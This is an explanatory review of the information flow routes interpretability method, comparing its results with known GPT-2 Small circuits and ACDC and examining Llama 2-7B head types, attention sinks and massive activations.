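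The choice of threshold matters most for the second measurement, activation frequency, which is the share of examples in which a head has at least one sub-edge in the routes. In each example, a head just above the threshold counts as much as one far above it. Suppose a head's strongest sub-edge has an importance of 0.035 in every example and the search always reaches it. The head's activation frequency is 1 at τ = 0.03 and 0 at τ = 0.04. A head that is always active in the GPT-2 Small measurements could therefore be missing from the graph drawn for the same task.

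The frequencies for GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 are also hard to compare, because the Llama 2 frequencies come from ordinary web text, where sentences vary in length and the strictness of the threshold varies with length. On a 14-token prompt, the two thresholds are about equally strict, at 5.1 times an equal share for GPT-2 Small and 4.5 times for Llama 2.

Many of the Llama 2 results don't depend on τ. Ferrando and Voita compared types of words, and ordinary text with code and arithmetic, by recording the importance of every head and feed-forward block without running the backward search. They did use a cutoff in some plots, which include heads for the specialized kinds of text only if their average importance exceeded 0.015.

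The paper gives each result at a single threshold, so it doesn't show how much the routes change between 0.01 and 0.04. The instructions for Meta's *LLM Transparency Tool*, the released version of the program, list threshold tuning as a function but don't recommend a value.

*Distilled Circuits* (2025) shows what a threshold sweep can reveal, although it uses a different method whose thresholds are on a different scale. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.30 barely changed the circuit's size, which stayed between 28 and 30 components, but the share of the model's original logit difference that the circuit preserved on its own fell from 91.9% to 70.7%. Removing the circuit left only about 4% of the logit difference at every threshold, so the most important components were probably in the circuit throughout.

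### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

One alternative is to fix the number of edges instead of τ. Taking the edges with the highest importance would not work, because an edge's importance is only its share of the node it feeds into, so the selection could fill up with strong edges in the lower layers that have no connection to the final vector.

Based on the backward search, a better way to rank edges is by cutoff, the value τ must fall below before an edge appears in the graph. An edge appears when some chain of edges links it to the final vector and every edge in the chain, including the edge itself, exceeds τ. Its cutoff is therefore the share of the weakest edge in its best chain, meaning the chain whose weakest edge is strongest. In the earlier path from "Mary" through "John" to "to", with shares of 0.2 and 0.1, the edge from "Mary" has a cutoff of 0.1, provided the other edges in the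 chain are stronger and no better chain exists.

A single pass down the layers can find these cutoffs for all edges. When the heads are filtered first, this calculation gives each attention edge the strength of its largest sub-edge. A researcher can then build the graph at every threshold from the vectors saved in one run of the model. To get 100 edges, the researcher can lower τ until 100 have joined, though tied edges join together and can push the count past 100.

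Graphs of equal size are easier to compare across models and prompts, since a stricter τ can't make one look simpler than another. But predictions may need different numbers of edges. A fixed number adds weak edges when a prediction relies on a few strong ones, and cuts useful edges when it relies on many.

Another option is to fix the share of the total contribution that the graph keeps. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* uses a cumulative influence threshold to choose nodes from a different kind of graph, produced by Anthropic's circuit-tracing software. We could apply the same idea at each node of the information flow graph by adding edges in order of importance until they account for, say, 0.90 of the total. In the earlier example, this would keep the residual connection, the "Mary" head and seven of the twelve "John" heads. "John" would stay in the graph, although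 the choice of which seven heads to keep would be arbitrary, since all twelve are equally important. The rule would keep more edges where many small contributions make up a node, whereas a fixed τ keeps fewer. It would also limit the total contribution lost at each node, which a fixed τ does not.

Researchers can also test circuits of many sizes instead of choosing one. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) does this for indirect object identification in two versions of a model, one with standard training and one with adversarial training, which aims to make models robust to misleading inputs. It ranked edges with a variant of edge attribution patching and added more until the circuit reached a target faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated (disabled).

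The adversarially trained model needed 1,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness and 2,000 to reach 95%, while the standard model needed 4,000 and 16,000. The two models tied at 80% and 85%, and at 70% the standard model needed fewer edges. Testing only at 70% would therefore have suggested that the standard model has the smaller circuit, although circuits below 85% don't count as working in that study. A similar curve for information flow routes would show how much of the model's behaviour each value of τ preserves, but it would require ablations at every size and so lose some of the speed of working from a single forward pass.

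*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) searches for a small set of components that is sufficient for each prediction, so the size of the set depends on the prediction rather than on a number chosen in advance. But the search succeeds for 96% of predictions on some models and only 44% on others, and it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set. Each result covers one position in the text and traces back only as far as the inputs to attention at that position. Information flow routes continue from there down to the input tokens, so replacing τ with a test of sufficiency would require searching a much larger graph.

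## Two known circuits in GPT-2 Small

Ferrando and Voita first applied their method to two tasks that other researchers had already analysed by patching. If the routes show which parts a model used, they should contain the heads from those earlier circuits. One task is indirect object identification, as in the Mary and John sentence. The other is greater-than, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" so that the second year is later than 1732. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists both among the behaviours that researchers have explained in detail by searching for circuits by hand.

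### The heads that find "Mary"

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates and picked the names at random from a list of 100. GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names in the sentence, cross out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit's 26 heads do roughly this. Wang and colleagues sorted the heads into seven classes and labelled each one by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer.

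| Class | Heads | Where they write | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | The word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record where it is |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The second "John" | Use the previous-token record to locate the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The final "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
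| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | The final "to" | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | The final "to" | Take over when the name movers are disabled |

Wang and colleagues started from the heads that directly affect the logits, worked back to the heads those depend on, and then checked what each class of heads does. The name movers, for example, put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" on average. To test whether these heads copy whatever they attend to, they passed the vectors of many names through each head's value and output matrices and converted the results into token scores. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

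The three-name prompts remove the repetition this mechanism relies on. In "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", a duplicate-token head at "Charlie" has no earlier "Charlie" to attend to. The name movers still have names to copy, but nothing in the prompt favors one of them. The previous-token heads can work as usual, because every token after the first has one before it.

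### How often each head appears in the routes

Ferrando and Voita extracted routes at τ = 0.03 for the original and the three-name prompts. They then calculated each head's activation frequency, which is the share of prompts whose routes include it.

On the original prompts, the routes consisted largely of heads from the known circuit, but they also included several other heads with frequencies close to 1. To see which heads were specific to the task, Ferrando and Voita subtracted each head's frequency on the three-name prompts from its frequency on the original ones. A head with frequencies of 0.98 and 0.97 gets a difference of 0.01, while a head with 0.90 and 0.20 gets 0.70.

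The extra heads disappeared after the subtraction, so they were just as active when no name was repeated. This would also explain why patching had not found them, since patching misses heads that matter equally for both sentences. Ferrando and Voita consider the result an advantage of their method because it can show both everything that contributed to a prediction and what distinguishes the task from a baseline.

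The match with the known circuit is looser than it sounds, partly because activation frequency ignores position. The 26 heads are 18% of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, but each matters only at a particular word, so Wang and colleagues count their circuit as 1.1% of all head-position pairs. A name mover would count as active even if its only sub-edge in the routes led to "store", where it has no role in the circuit. Ferrando and Voita also present the match as a plot of frequencies, without counting how many of the 26 heads the routes recovered.

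A perfect match should not be the goal, because Wang and colleagues found the eight backup name movers only by disabling the regular ones. Four of the eight resemble name movers even in the unaltered model, but the others behave in various ways. There is no particular reason to expect a method that examines only the unaltered run to select those other four.

The subtraction can miss or exaggerate a change because activation frequency measures only how often a head passes the threshold, not by how much. Suppose the search always reaches a head, and the head's strongest sub-edge has an importance of 0.30 in every original prompt and 0.04 in every three-name prompt. The head's frequency is 1 in both conditions, so the difference is 0. If the importance instead falls from 0.031 to 0.029, crossing the threshold, the difference is 1. Comparing average importances would avoid this problem. Ferrando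 and Voita use averages in some of their Llama 2 experiments, but not here.

### Equal contributions with different content

Subtracting the three-name frequencies also removed the previous-token heads, although they belong to the known circuit. Ferrando and Voita conclude that these heads matter for both kinds of prompt and are not specific to the task, which they say patching had missed. This fits their later results on Llama 2, where previous-token heads are important throughout ordinary text.

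These heads seem to be generally active, but the task still depends on them. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside their circuit with its average over three-name prompts, the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" was 3.10. When they also replaced the outputs of the two previous-token heads in this way, the gap fell to 1.31.

In the original prompt, one of these previous-token heads records at "went" that the previous word was "John". The induction heads at the second "John" use that record to locate the first "John". In the three-name prompt, the previous-token head writes to the same position but records "Bob". If a researcher patches this record into the original run, the induction heads at the second "John" have no matching record to use. The previous-token head may contribute just as much to the vector at "went" in both prompts, but it writes different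 information.

Importance scores can miss such a difference completely. Suppose the residual stream brings (3, 3) to a node. In one prompt a head adds (2, 0), and in another it adds (0, 2):

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Residual vector | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Vector from the head | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Sum | (5, 3) | (3, 5) |
| Proximity of the residual | 6 | 6 |
| Proximity of the head | 2 | 2 |
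| Importance of the head | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" equals the first coordinate minus the second, it is 2 in the first prompt and −2 in the second. Patching the head's output from the second prompt into the first would change the answer from "Mary" to "John". The head's importance is the same in both prompts, so the difference in importance is zero.

In a similar experiment, Wang and colleagues swapped the two names in the opening clause, so that "When Mary and John went to the store" became "When John and Mary went to the store". The right answer is still "Mary", and the same heads presumably do the same jobs, but the first "John" has moved. When they copied the output of the four S-inhibition heads from the swapped sentences into the original ones, the gap between the two names went from 3.55 to −0.99. The model now slightly preferred "John", because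 the copied vectors steered the name movers away from the position of "Mary". The routes for both versions would probably contain the same S-inhibition heads with similar importance.

### The heads that read the year

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) built their prompts from one template, "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". They used 120 nouns, such as "war" and "pilgrimage", and start years ending in 02 to 98. They scored the model by adding up the probabilities of the two-digit endings later than the start year and subtracting the probabilities of the rest. GPT-2 Small scored 81.7% on average over 10,000 prompts, where 100% would mean it put all its probability on later years.

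GPT-2 splits a year such as 1732 into two tokens, "17" and "32". In the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found, seven heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to "32" and copy it to the end of the prompt. The last four feed-forward blocks then use it to raise the scores of later years. For their contrastive prompts, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. If they patch a component that normally raises the scores of years after 32, it raises the scores of years after 01 instead, including the wrong answers 02 to 32.

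Ferrando and Voita found that at τ = 0.03 the heads from this circuit were among the most important in the routes, though many other heads were important too. Two of the circuit's seven heads, 5.5 and 6.9, also belong to the indirect object circuit, so finding them in the routes is only weak evidence about this task in particular.

The comparison covers only attention heads, although the feed-forward blocks do the greater-than computation. When Hanna and colleagues patched only feed-forward block 10's direct contribution to the logits, performance dropped by 56%. But including feed-forward blocks would have been a weak test, because they pass the threshold so easily that most would probably appear whether or not the task needs them.

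Ferrando and Voita also extracted routes for both tasks from OPT-125m. They show example graphs and report that the routes are similar to those of GPT-2 Small. The similarity is in the connections between words and layers rather than in particular heads, because head numbers don't correspond between separately trained models. The similarity suggests that the routes aren't specific to GPT-2 Small, but Ferrando and Voita don't measure how similar the graphs are or compare OPT-125m's heads with a patching circuit.

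### The dispute over the comparison year

Ferrando and Voita then extracted routes for the prompts with start years ending in 01. The frequencies barely changed, and every head important for the original prompts was also important for these. They say this contradicts Hanna and colleagues but is expected, because the end year still has to be greater than the start year. With start years ending in 00, the greater-than heads became less important. They cite this difference as evidence that patching is fragile and its results subjective.

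However, Hanna and colleagues wanted the 01 prompts to activate the same heads. They advise other researchers to choose an altered prompt from the same sort of task as the original, so that both activate the same circuit but have different answers. For a study of factual recall, they suggest comparing "Paris is the capital of" with "Rome is the capital of". Patching between these prompts identifies the parts of the model that carry information about Paris rather than Rome, and it works best if the same parts are active in both.

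Their experiments on the heads' inputs support this reading. A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies from there. When Hanna and colleagues replaced the queries and keys with those from 01 prompts, performance fell by 15%, but replacing the values stopped the circuit from working. The most important difference between the prompts was therefore in what the heads copied, which activation frequency does not measure.

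Hanna and colleagues also found that attention to the last two digits of the start year is rather low when those digits are 01, which they show for head 7.10. Activation frequency can miss this kind of change too, as long as the head stays above the threshold.

The 00 prompts have a different problem, which is that GPT-2 normally treats "1700" as a single token. Hanna and colleagues excluded such years for this reason. If Ferrando and Voita used the normal tokenization, their 00 prompts had no separate two-digit token for the greater-than heads to attend to. If they forced a split into "17" and "00", the prompts contained a token pair that would not occur in ordinary text. They don't discuss this, and either case could make the heads less active for reasons unrelated to comparing numbers.

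Their explanation also fits the 00 result poorly. They argue that a start year of 01 requires greater-than reasoning because some endings, such as 00, would be wrong. But if the end year has to be later, a start year of 00 also rules out 00. The two prompts then differ in only one permitted ending, 01, so they require almost the same reasoning. The change in tokens is therefore a more likely cause of the drop in activity.

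A better way to switch off the greater-than heads might be to keep the two-digit token and change the task. Hanna and colleagues tried prompts of the form "17YY is smaller than 17" and found that GPT-2 always repeated YY, using a different set of heads and feed-forward blocks. But these prompts differ from the original ones in length and structure, so comparing the two would also pick up differences in grammar.

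Ferrando and Voita are right that patching results depend on the template. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly reports that ACDC, the automated patching algorithm it introduces, and two other methods were very sensitive to the choice of altered inputs. On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced values with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with values from other inputs.

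Each altered prompt tests something different, so this dependence doesn't make the results subjective. Patching from 01 prompts tests which parts of the model carry the information that the year is 32 rather than 01, while patching from a sentence without a year would test which parts respond to years at all.

Ferrando and Voita's subtraction also depends on the baseline. Subtracting frequencies would remove nearly all the greater-than heads with 01 as the baseline, and would leave more of them with 00. The routes for the original prompts alone don't depend on a baseline, but they don't separate task-specific heads from those that are active in any sentence.

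### Five seconds against eight minutes

Ferrando and Voita report that their method found the routes for the indirect object task in 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC on a batch of 50 examples with a single GPU. They round this 96-fold difference to 100. They took the ACDC time from the paper that introduced it, so the two measurements may come from different hardware, which may explain some of the difference.

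Most of the gap probably comes from the methods. Both search backwards from the output and use a threshold to decide which edges to keep. Information flow routes calculate each edge's share from vectors saved in one run. ACDC tests each edge separately by replacing what it carries with the value from an altered prompt, running the model again, and measuring how far the predicted probabilities move. If they move by less than the threshold, ACDC removes the edge. Otherwise, it keeps the edge and tests the edges upstream of it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges in this scheme, so a search can require thousands of runs.

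The two methods also produce different things:

| | Information flow routes | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Result for 50 prompts | 50 graphs, one per prompt | One graph for the whole task |
| What an edge connects | The vectors of tokens after successive blocks | Components, such as two heads |
| What keeps an edge in the graph | Its share of the sum at a node | The effect of replacing it on the output |
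| Altered prompts | Not needed | Needed |

An ACDC graph can contain an edge from head 7.9 to head 9.9, meaning that changing what 7.9 sends to 9.9 affects the output. The routes show that both heads add vectors to the residual stream at "to", but not whether 9.9 used what 7.9 wrote. This matters for the indirect object task because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, and Ferrando and Voita's method doesn't count that effect. Even if the routes contained all 26 heads, they would not show how those heads work together.

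The hundredfold figure therefore compares the time needed to get two different results. The speed is still useful to a researcher who wants graphs for thousands of ordinary sentences. Comparing the routes with a baseline requires a second set of prompts, so it takes about twice as long, but it would still be roughly 50 times faster than ACDC.

The method's speed advantage over ACDC should be larger on larger models, because the number of possible connections between heads grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. Llama 2-7B has 1,024 heads, about seven times as many as GPT-2 Small, so ACDC would have about 50 times as many connections to consider, and each run would take longer. The advantage over edge attribution patching, which needs only a few passes, should be much smaller, but Ferrando and Voita didn't time their method against it.

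### Matching heads without ablating the rest

In both comparisons, Ferrando and Voita checked how often the known heads appeared in the routes. They did not ablate the parts outside the routes to see whether the model could still do the task.

The researchers who found the two circuits did run this test. Wang and colleagues kept only the 26 heads of their circuit active and preserved 87% of the gap between "Mary" and "John". Hanna and colleagues gave the original prompt to their circuit and the 01 prompt to everything else, and performance fell only from 81.7% to 72.7%. When they swapped the two prompts, it fell to −36.6%, meaning the model put more probability on wrong years than on right ones.

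Without an ablation, the value of agreement with a known circuit depends on how accurate that circuit is. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* also scores its methods against published circuits, and warns that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

Wang and colleagues' results show that their list of heads is not the only reasonable one. A simpler circuit, with 13 of the 26 heads and no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's gap of 3.56, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. They also looked for sets of heads that, when removed from both the 26-head circuit and the full model, left the two with different gaps. The largest difference they found was 3.09, so the full model could partly do the task in ways that the circuit doesn't include. A head that appears in the routes but not on the list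 may therefore be a mistake by Ferrando and Voita's method or a part of the mechanism that Wang and colleagues missed.

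## Llama 2 on ordinary text: heads that matter across predictions

The prompts about Mary and John and about start years each isolate one behaviour. Ferrando and Voita also looked for heads that contribute to predictions in general, by running Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences from C4, a large collection of web text. Llama 2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

### Importance at every position

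For most of this experiment, Ferrando and Voita computed the importance of every sub-edge and feed-forward edge at every position, without running the backward search to check which edges belonged to a prediction's routes. They then summed each head's sub-edges over all its source tokens, which gave 1,056 numbers per position, one for each of the 1,024 heads and one for each of the 32 feed-forward blocks.

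If a head at "store" has an importance of 0.020 from "the", 0.005 from "to" and 0.001 from "When", the list records only the total for that head, 0.026, and not which tokens it came from.

Each list covers only what the blocks added at one position. If a head at "to" attends to "Mary", the list for "to" includes that head's contribution, but the contributions that brought information from earlier words to "Mary" are in the list for "Mary". The lists therefore show which components are active at a given kind of word, not how information from the rest of the sentence reached it.

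### Parts of speech on a two-dimensional map

Each list is a point in a space with 1,056 dimensions. Ferrando and Voita drew these points on a plane with t-SNE, a standard technique for visualizing high-dimensional data. t-SNE uses the distances in the original space to estimate how likely each pair of points is to be neighbours. It then moves the points on the plane until their neighbours match these estimates as closely as possible. Two positions should end up close together if the same components contributed to them in similar proportions.

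Ferrando and Voita coloured each point by the part of speech of the token at that position, as labelled by an automatic tagger. Function words, such as determiners and prepositions, formed clusters by part of speech. Content words mostly shared one large cluster, although verbs separated somewhat from nouns. They conclude that the model has typical routes for function words, but that how it processes content words depends on the wider context.

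The contrast may also reflect how many different words each class contains. English has thousands of nouns but few determiners, and "the" accounts for a large share of determiner uses, so a determiner cluster may consist mainly of "the". If the components respond to part of speech rather than to particular words, rare determiners should fall in the same cluster as "the", but Ferrando and Voita don't report checking this.

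Llama 2's tokenizer splits many words into several tokens, or subwords, and the clearest division was between first subwords and later ones. Numbers likewise formed two clusters, one for first digits and one for later digits.

The pattern was weaker when Ferrando and Voita coloured the same points by the next word's part of speech. They suggest that the lower layers process the input in a generic way, while the upper layers prepare the output and depend on more than part of speech. Two features of the experiment also favour the current word. The next word came from the text rather than from the model's own prediction, which they acknowledge adds some noise. The lower layers are more active than most of the upper ones, so they probably influence the distances between lists more.

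A t-SNE map is useful for noticing groups but is weak evidence about them. It preserves neighbours rather than distances, so the gap between two clusters and the size of each are poor measures of how different they are. The layout depends on the random starting positions and on a setting for how many neighbours each point should have. With some settings, even random data can appear to form clusters. The map also doesn't show which of the 1,056 numbers separate one group from another. Feed-forward blocks generally have higher importance than single heads, so a few of their 32 entries could account for much of a separation unless all the entries are first put on a common scale, which Ferrando and Voita don't describe doing.

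Ferrando and Voita say that the component contributions let us infer the part of speech of a function word "rather accurately", but give no accuracy figure. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier on the contributions from some sentences and measure how often it identifies the part of speech in others. The division between first and later subwords has better support, because they then found heads that behave differently in the two cases.

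### Heads that read the previous token

Earlier research on machine translation suggested two kinds of head to look for. In 2019, Voita and colleagues found that the most important heads in the encoders of translation models were those that read the previous token. The same year, Correia and colleagues found heads in such encoders that combine the subwords of a word.

Ferrando and Voita call a head a previous-token head if the previous token has more than half of the influence on the head's output in at least 70% of cases. They measure influence by each token's contribution to that output, not by attention weights. For example, if a head's sub-edges have importances of 0.03 from the previous token and 0.01 from each of two other tokens, the previous token has 60% of the influence, so this case counts towards the 70%. Measuring contributions matters because a head can give most of its attention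 weight to an attention sink while the previous token has most of the influence.

Llama 2-7B has several heads that meet this definition, and almost all of them are by far the most important heads in their layers. This fits the results from GPT-2 Small, where the previous-token heads were active whether or not a name was repeated. The definition doesn't require a head to be important. It concerns only how a head divides its influence, so a head that adds almost nothing could also qualify.

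However, the ranking may favour previous-token heads. Ferrando and Voita present it in a plot of activation frequency at τ = 0.01, where a head counts as active only if at least one of its sub-edges exceeds the threshold. If two heads each supply 0.04 of the vector at every position, one that takes all of it from the previous token has an activation frequency of 1, while one that takes 0.004 from each of ten tokens has an activation frequency of 0. A previous-token head by definition reads mostly from one token, so it passes the threshold more easily than other heads with the same total importance. Ranking the heads by their average entries in the 1,056-number lists would avoid this, because each entry combines all of a head's sub-edges.

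The plot also shows only the more important half of the heads. Any previous-token heads in the other half would be missing from it.

### Heads that join the pieces of a word

A subword-merging head has to meet two conditions, and it must not already count as a previous-token head:

1. In at least 70% of cases, more than half of its influence at a later subword comes from previous subwords of the same word.
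2. In at least 70% of cases, its total influence at a first subword is no more than 0.005%.

Suppose the tokenizer splits a word into "inter", "pret" and "ability". At "ability", a subword-merging head takes more than half of its input from "inter" and "pret" together. At "pret", the only earlier subword is also the previous token, so a previous-token head would behave the same way. The two kinds differ most at "inter", where a previous-token head reads the word before it, while a subword-merging head contributes almost nothing because there is no earlier subword.

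A head can meet the very low limit of 0.005% even if its output is not small, because a head that writes in the opposite direction to the total, or in an unrelated one, can have an importance of zero.

Ferrando and Voita found several subword-merging heads in the lower part of the network that are among the most important in their layers. They use these heads to explain why first and later subwords separate on the t-SNE map. This is plausible, but the definition of a subword-merging head already requires it to be nearly inactive at first subwords. It is more informative that Llama 2-7B has such heads at all and that they rank highly despite contributing only at some positions. Correia and colleagues had described heads with this function but had not studied their overall importance.

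### Activity from the bottom layer to the top

Both heads and feed-forward blocks are most active in the lower layers. In higher layers, individual heads activate less often and the feed-forward blocks become less important. Ferrando and Voita attribute this to the lower layers extracting general information from the input and the upper layers performing more specialized operations that only some predictions need.

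Some of this decline would occur even if every block's output were the same size, because a block's importance is its share of a sum that grows with each block. Suppose the starting vector and the outputs of all 64 blocks have the same L1 length and never cancel. The first block then supplies half of the sum at that point, the tenth 1/11 (0.09), and the last 1/65 (0.015). In a real model, the outputs may grow from layer to layer, which would slow the decline. A fair test of whether the upper layers are more specialized would compare the importances with the lengths of the outputs.

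The last feed-forward block is an exception to the decline. Its high importance means that it changes the vector considerably just before the model converts that vector into next-token scores. The backward search starts there, so this block will appear in the routes for most ordinary predictions.

### The first full stop

One cluster of punctuation stands apart from the rest of the t-SNE map. Of its 826 points, 823 represent the first full stop in a text. At these positions, blocks in the first few and last few layers contribute substantially, but in all the layers between, the average importance of every head and feed-forward block is close to zero. Even at τ = 0.01, the graph for such a position consists largely of residual edges that carry the vector upwards unchanged.

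Ferrando and Voita found that later tokens attend to the first full stop much as they do to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that the tokenizer places before the text. Their attention map for one head in layer 18 shows this. Before the first full stop, the head puts much of its attention on the marker. Afterward, it divides this attention between the marker and the full stop, which becomes a second attention sink.

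This also happens when the full stop doesn't end a sentence, as with the one after "St" in a text that begins "For the second game in a row, St. Thomas". Ferrando and Voita suggest investigating whether this ever causes errors in the text the model generates.

One head's attention map is limited evidence, but a separate group found the same behaviour across the model. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the scores that determine attention in Llama 2-7B and averaged them over all heads in each layer. From layer 3 upwards, attention concentrated on the first token in the text and the first full stop or newline.

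### Two coordinates with huge values

These two tokens also have unusual vectors. In Llama 2-7B, the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, and most of them hold values well below 1. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that coordinates 1415 and 2533 hold values in the hundreds or thousands at the two tokens, which they call massive activations. They appear in the output of layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. These layers cover most of the range where Ferrando and Voita found almost no contributions.

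The feed-forward block in layer 2 writes them. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, identified this block as the source of the large vector at the beginning-of-sequence token, which lies mainly in directions that have little effect on the next-token scores. In the larger Llama 2-13B, a block in the fourth layer does the same, and blocks near the top erase the vector. Ferrando and Voita's preprint cites this work as a possible explanation for the full stops.

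*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) later explained how an ordinary full stop can end up with such a vector. The responsible feed-forward block amplifies one direction in its input. It makes two transformed copies of the input and multiplies them coordinate by coordinate. When the input lines up with that direction, both copies grow, so doubling the input's component along it quadruples the output in the affected coordinates. Most tokens' vectors barely point in that direction, so the block has no such effect on them.

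The first token develops huge values because its attention heads can attend only to the token itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This map turns the token's vector towards the direction that the feed-forward block amplifies. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2-7B's vocabulary in first position, 31,887 developed huge values.

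A similar process leads to the same result for full stops and newlines. In the early layers, many heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself, whatever came before, so the model processes a full stop in the middle of a text much as if it were the first token. This would explain the "St. Thomas" example, because the early heads take in little information from the words that show what the full stop is for. It doesn't explain why only the first full stop in a text behaves this way in Llama 2-7B, since later ones start from the same token vector.

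Sun, Chen and colleagues also set four of these values to zero in the output of layer 2, and the model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set the same four values to their averages over 100 other texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these values being present, but they do not store anything about the particular text.

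In several short texts, attention also brought almost the same combined vector from the two positions to every later token, so the vector worked like a fixed bias. If a route leads back to the first full stop, the edge probably carries this bias rather than information about the sentence before it.

The accuracy test also shows that a position can be important even when the blocks in the middle layers have near-zero importance there. Near-zero importance means only that those blocks added little to what layer 2 had written. The routes can still capture layer 2's contribution, since its feed-forward block supplies most of the vector and should have high importance at that node.

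### How much of the effect comes from the L1 measure

The importances may be near zero because the middle blocks write very little at the full stop. Alternatively, the blocks may write as much there as elsewhere, but the two huge coordinates may make everything else look small, because the method attributes values carried up unchanged to the residual connection.

We can estimate the second effect from the magnitudes reported by Sun, Chen and colleagues. In one example from Llama 2-7B, the four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, split between the two special tokens. They don't say which two belong to the full stop, but the two smallest and the two largest give lower and upper limits on their total. The median magnitude was 0.2, and a tenth of the values exceeded 0.6, so an average of about 0.25 is reasonable. If the other 4,094 coordinates are about as large at the full stop as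 at other tokens, their combined L1 length is roughly 1,000.

| | Two smallest values | Two largest values |
|---|---|---|
| L1 length of the two huge coordinates | 1,279 | 4,169 |
| L1 length of the other 4,094 coordinates | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of the total in the two huge coordinates | 56% | 81% |
| Importance of a block that supplies 0.20 of the other coordinates | 0.09 | 0.04 |

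By this estimate, two huge coordinates reduce the other shares to between a half and a fifth of their usual size. This could push many heads below τ = 0.01, which helps explain why the graphs consist mostly of residual edges. But it would not reduce a feed-forward block's share from 0.20 to nearly zero. The reduction would be larger in the early layers if the ordinary coordinates are smaller there, because the two huge ones hardly change.

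Euclidean distance would have made the effect far stronger, because squaring the values gives the two huge coordinates more than 99.9% of the total, even with the two smallest values. L1 distance only partly limits this dominance here.

The rest of the reduction probably comes from the blocks themselves. Llama 2's RMSNorm step divides by the root mean square, which is about 0.3 at an ordinary token in the example above. At the full stop, it is at least 14, so the ordinary coordinates shrink about 50 times more than usual. The blocks then receive almost the same input at every such token, with two large coordinates and the rest near zero, so they should produce almost the same output each time. The normalization doesn't force that output to be small, since the input as a whole has its usual length, but the model may have learned to write little in response to it.

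Another reason for the attention blocks' small shares is that a full stop attending mainly to itself and the beginning-of-sequence token reads from two sinks, and sinks usually have short value vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues add that the middle blocks typically contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to the huge coordinates than those coordinates already hold. Recalculating the importances without coordinates 1415 and 2533 would separate the two causes directly. If the middle blocks' shares stayed near zero, the blocks would really be writing little.

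The same coordinates cause a different problem where the model cancels their huge values. In Llama 2-7B, the feed-forward block in layer 31 does this by writing nearly equal values with the opposite sign. Suppose it adds −802 and −477 to coordinates that hold 802 and 477, changes nothing else, and leaves a sum with an L1 length of 1,000. The residual vector is 1,279 from the sum, which is more than 1,000, so its proximity is zero. The feed-forward vector is even farther away, so its proximity is also zero, and both importances are undefined.

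If the sum had an L1 length of 2,000 instead, the residual connection would have an importance of 1 and the feed-forward block an importance of 0, even though the block had just made the largest change at that position in 29 layers. Cancellation in two coordinates is enough for this to happen. In practice, the block may also write large values in other coordinates, which would raise its score.

### Other models

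The results on parts of speech, previous-token heads and subword-merging heads come from a single model, Llama 2-7B, released in 2023. Ferrando and Voita acknowledge that they experimented only on the GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 families. Previous-token heads may well be common in other models, since they also appear in GPT-2 Small and in translation encoders, but they may not rank the same there as in Llama 2-7B.

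The behaviour of the first full stop does not extend even to the whole Llama 2 family. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in every language model they examined, but on different tokens:

| Models | Tokens with massive activations |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, MPT, Llama 2-13B | The first token only |
| Llama 2-7B and its chat version | The first token and the first full stop or newline |
| Llama 2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 | The first token, various punctuation marks, and some common words such as "and" or "of" |

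*House of Cards* (2024) reports the same difference between the two smaller Llama 2 models. It also shows that in Llama 2-7B, putting the beginning-of-sequence token before a text that starts with "Summer" shifts the massive activations from that word to the token. The first full stop still has massive activations.

This difference may explain an apparent conflict with Cancedda, who noticed that some tokens in Llama 2-13B receive a lot of attention from later tokens. He suspected that they were additional sinks with vectors like that of the beginning-of-sequence token. But their similarity to that vector was close to zero, about the same as for other tokens, and he left the question open. Ferrando and Voita studied the 7B model, where a second token does play the same role as the beginning-of-sequence token.

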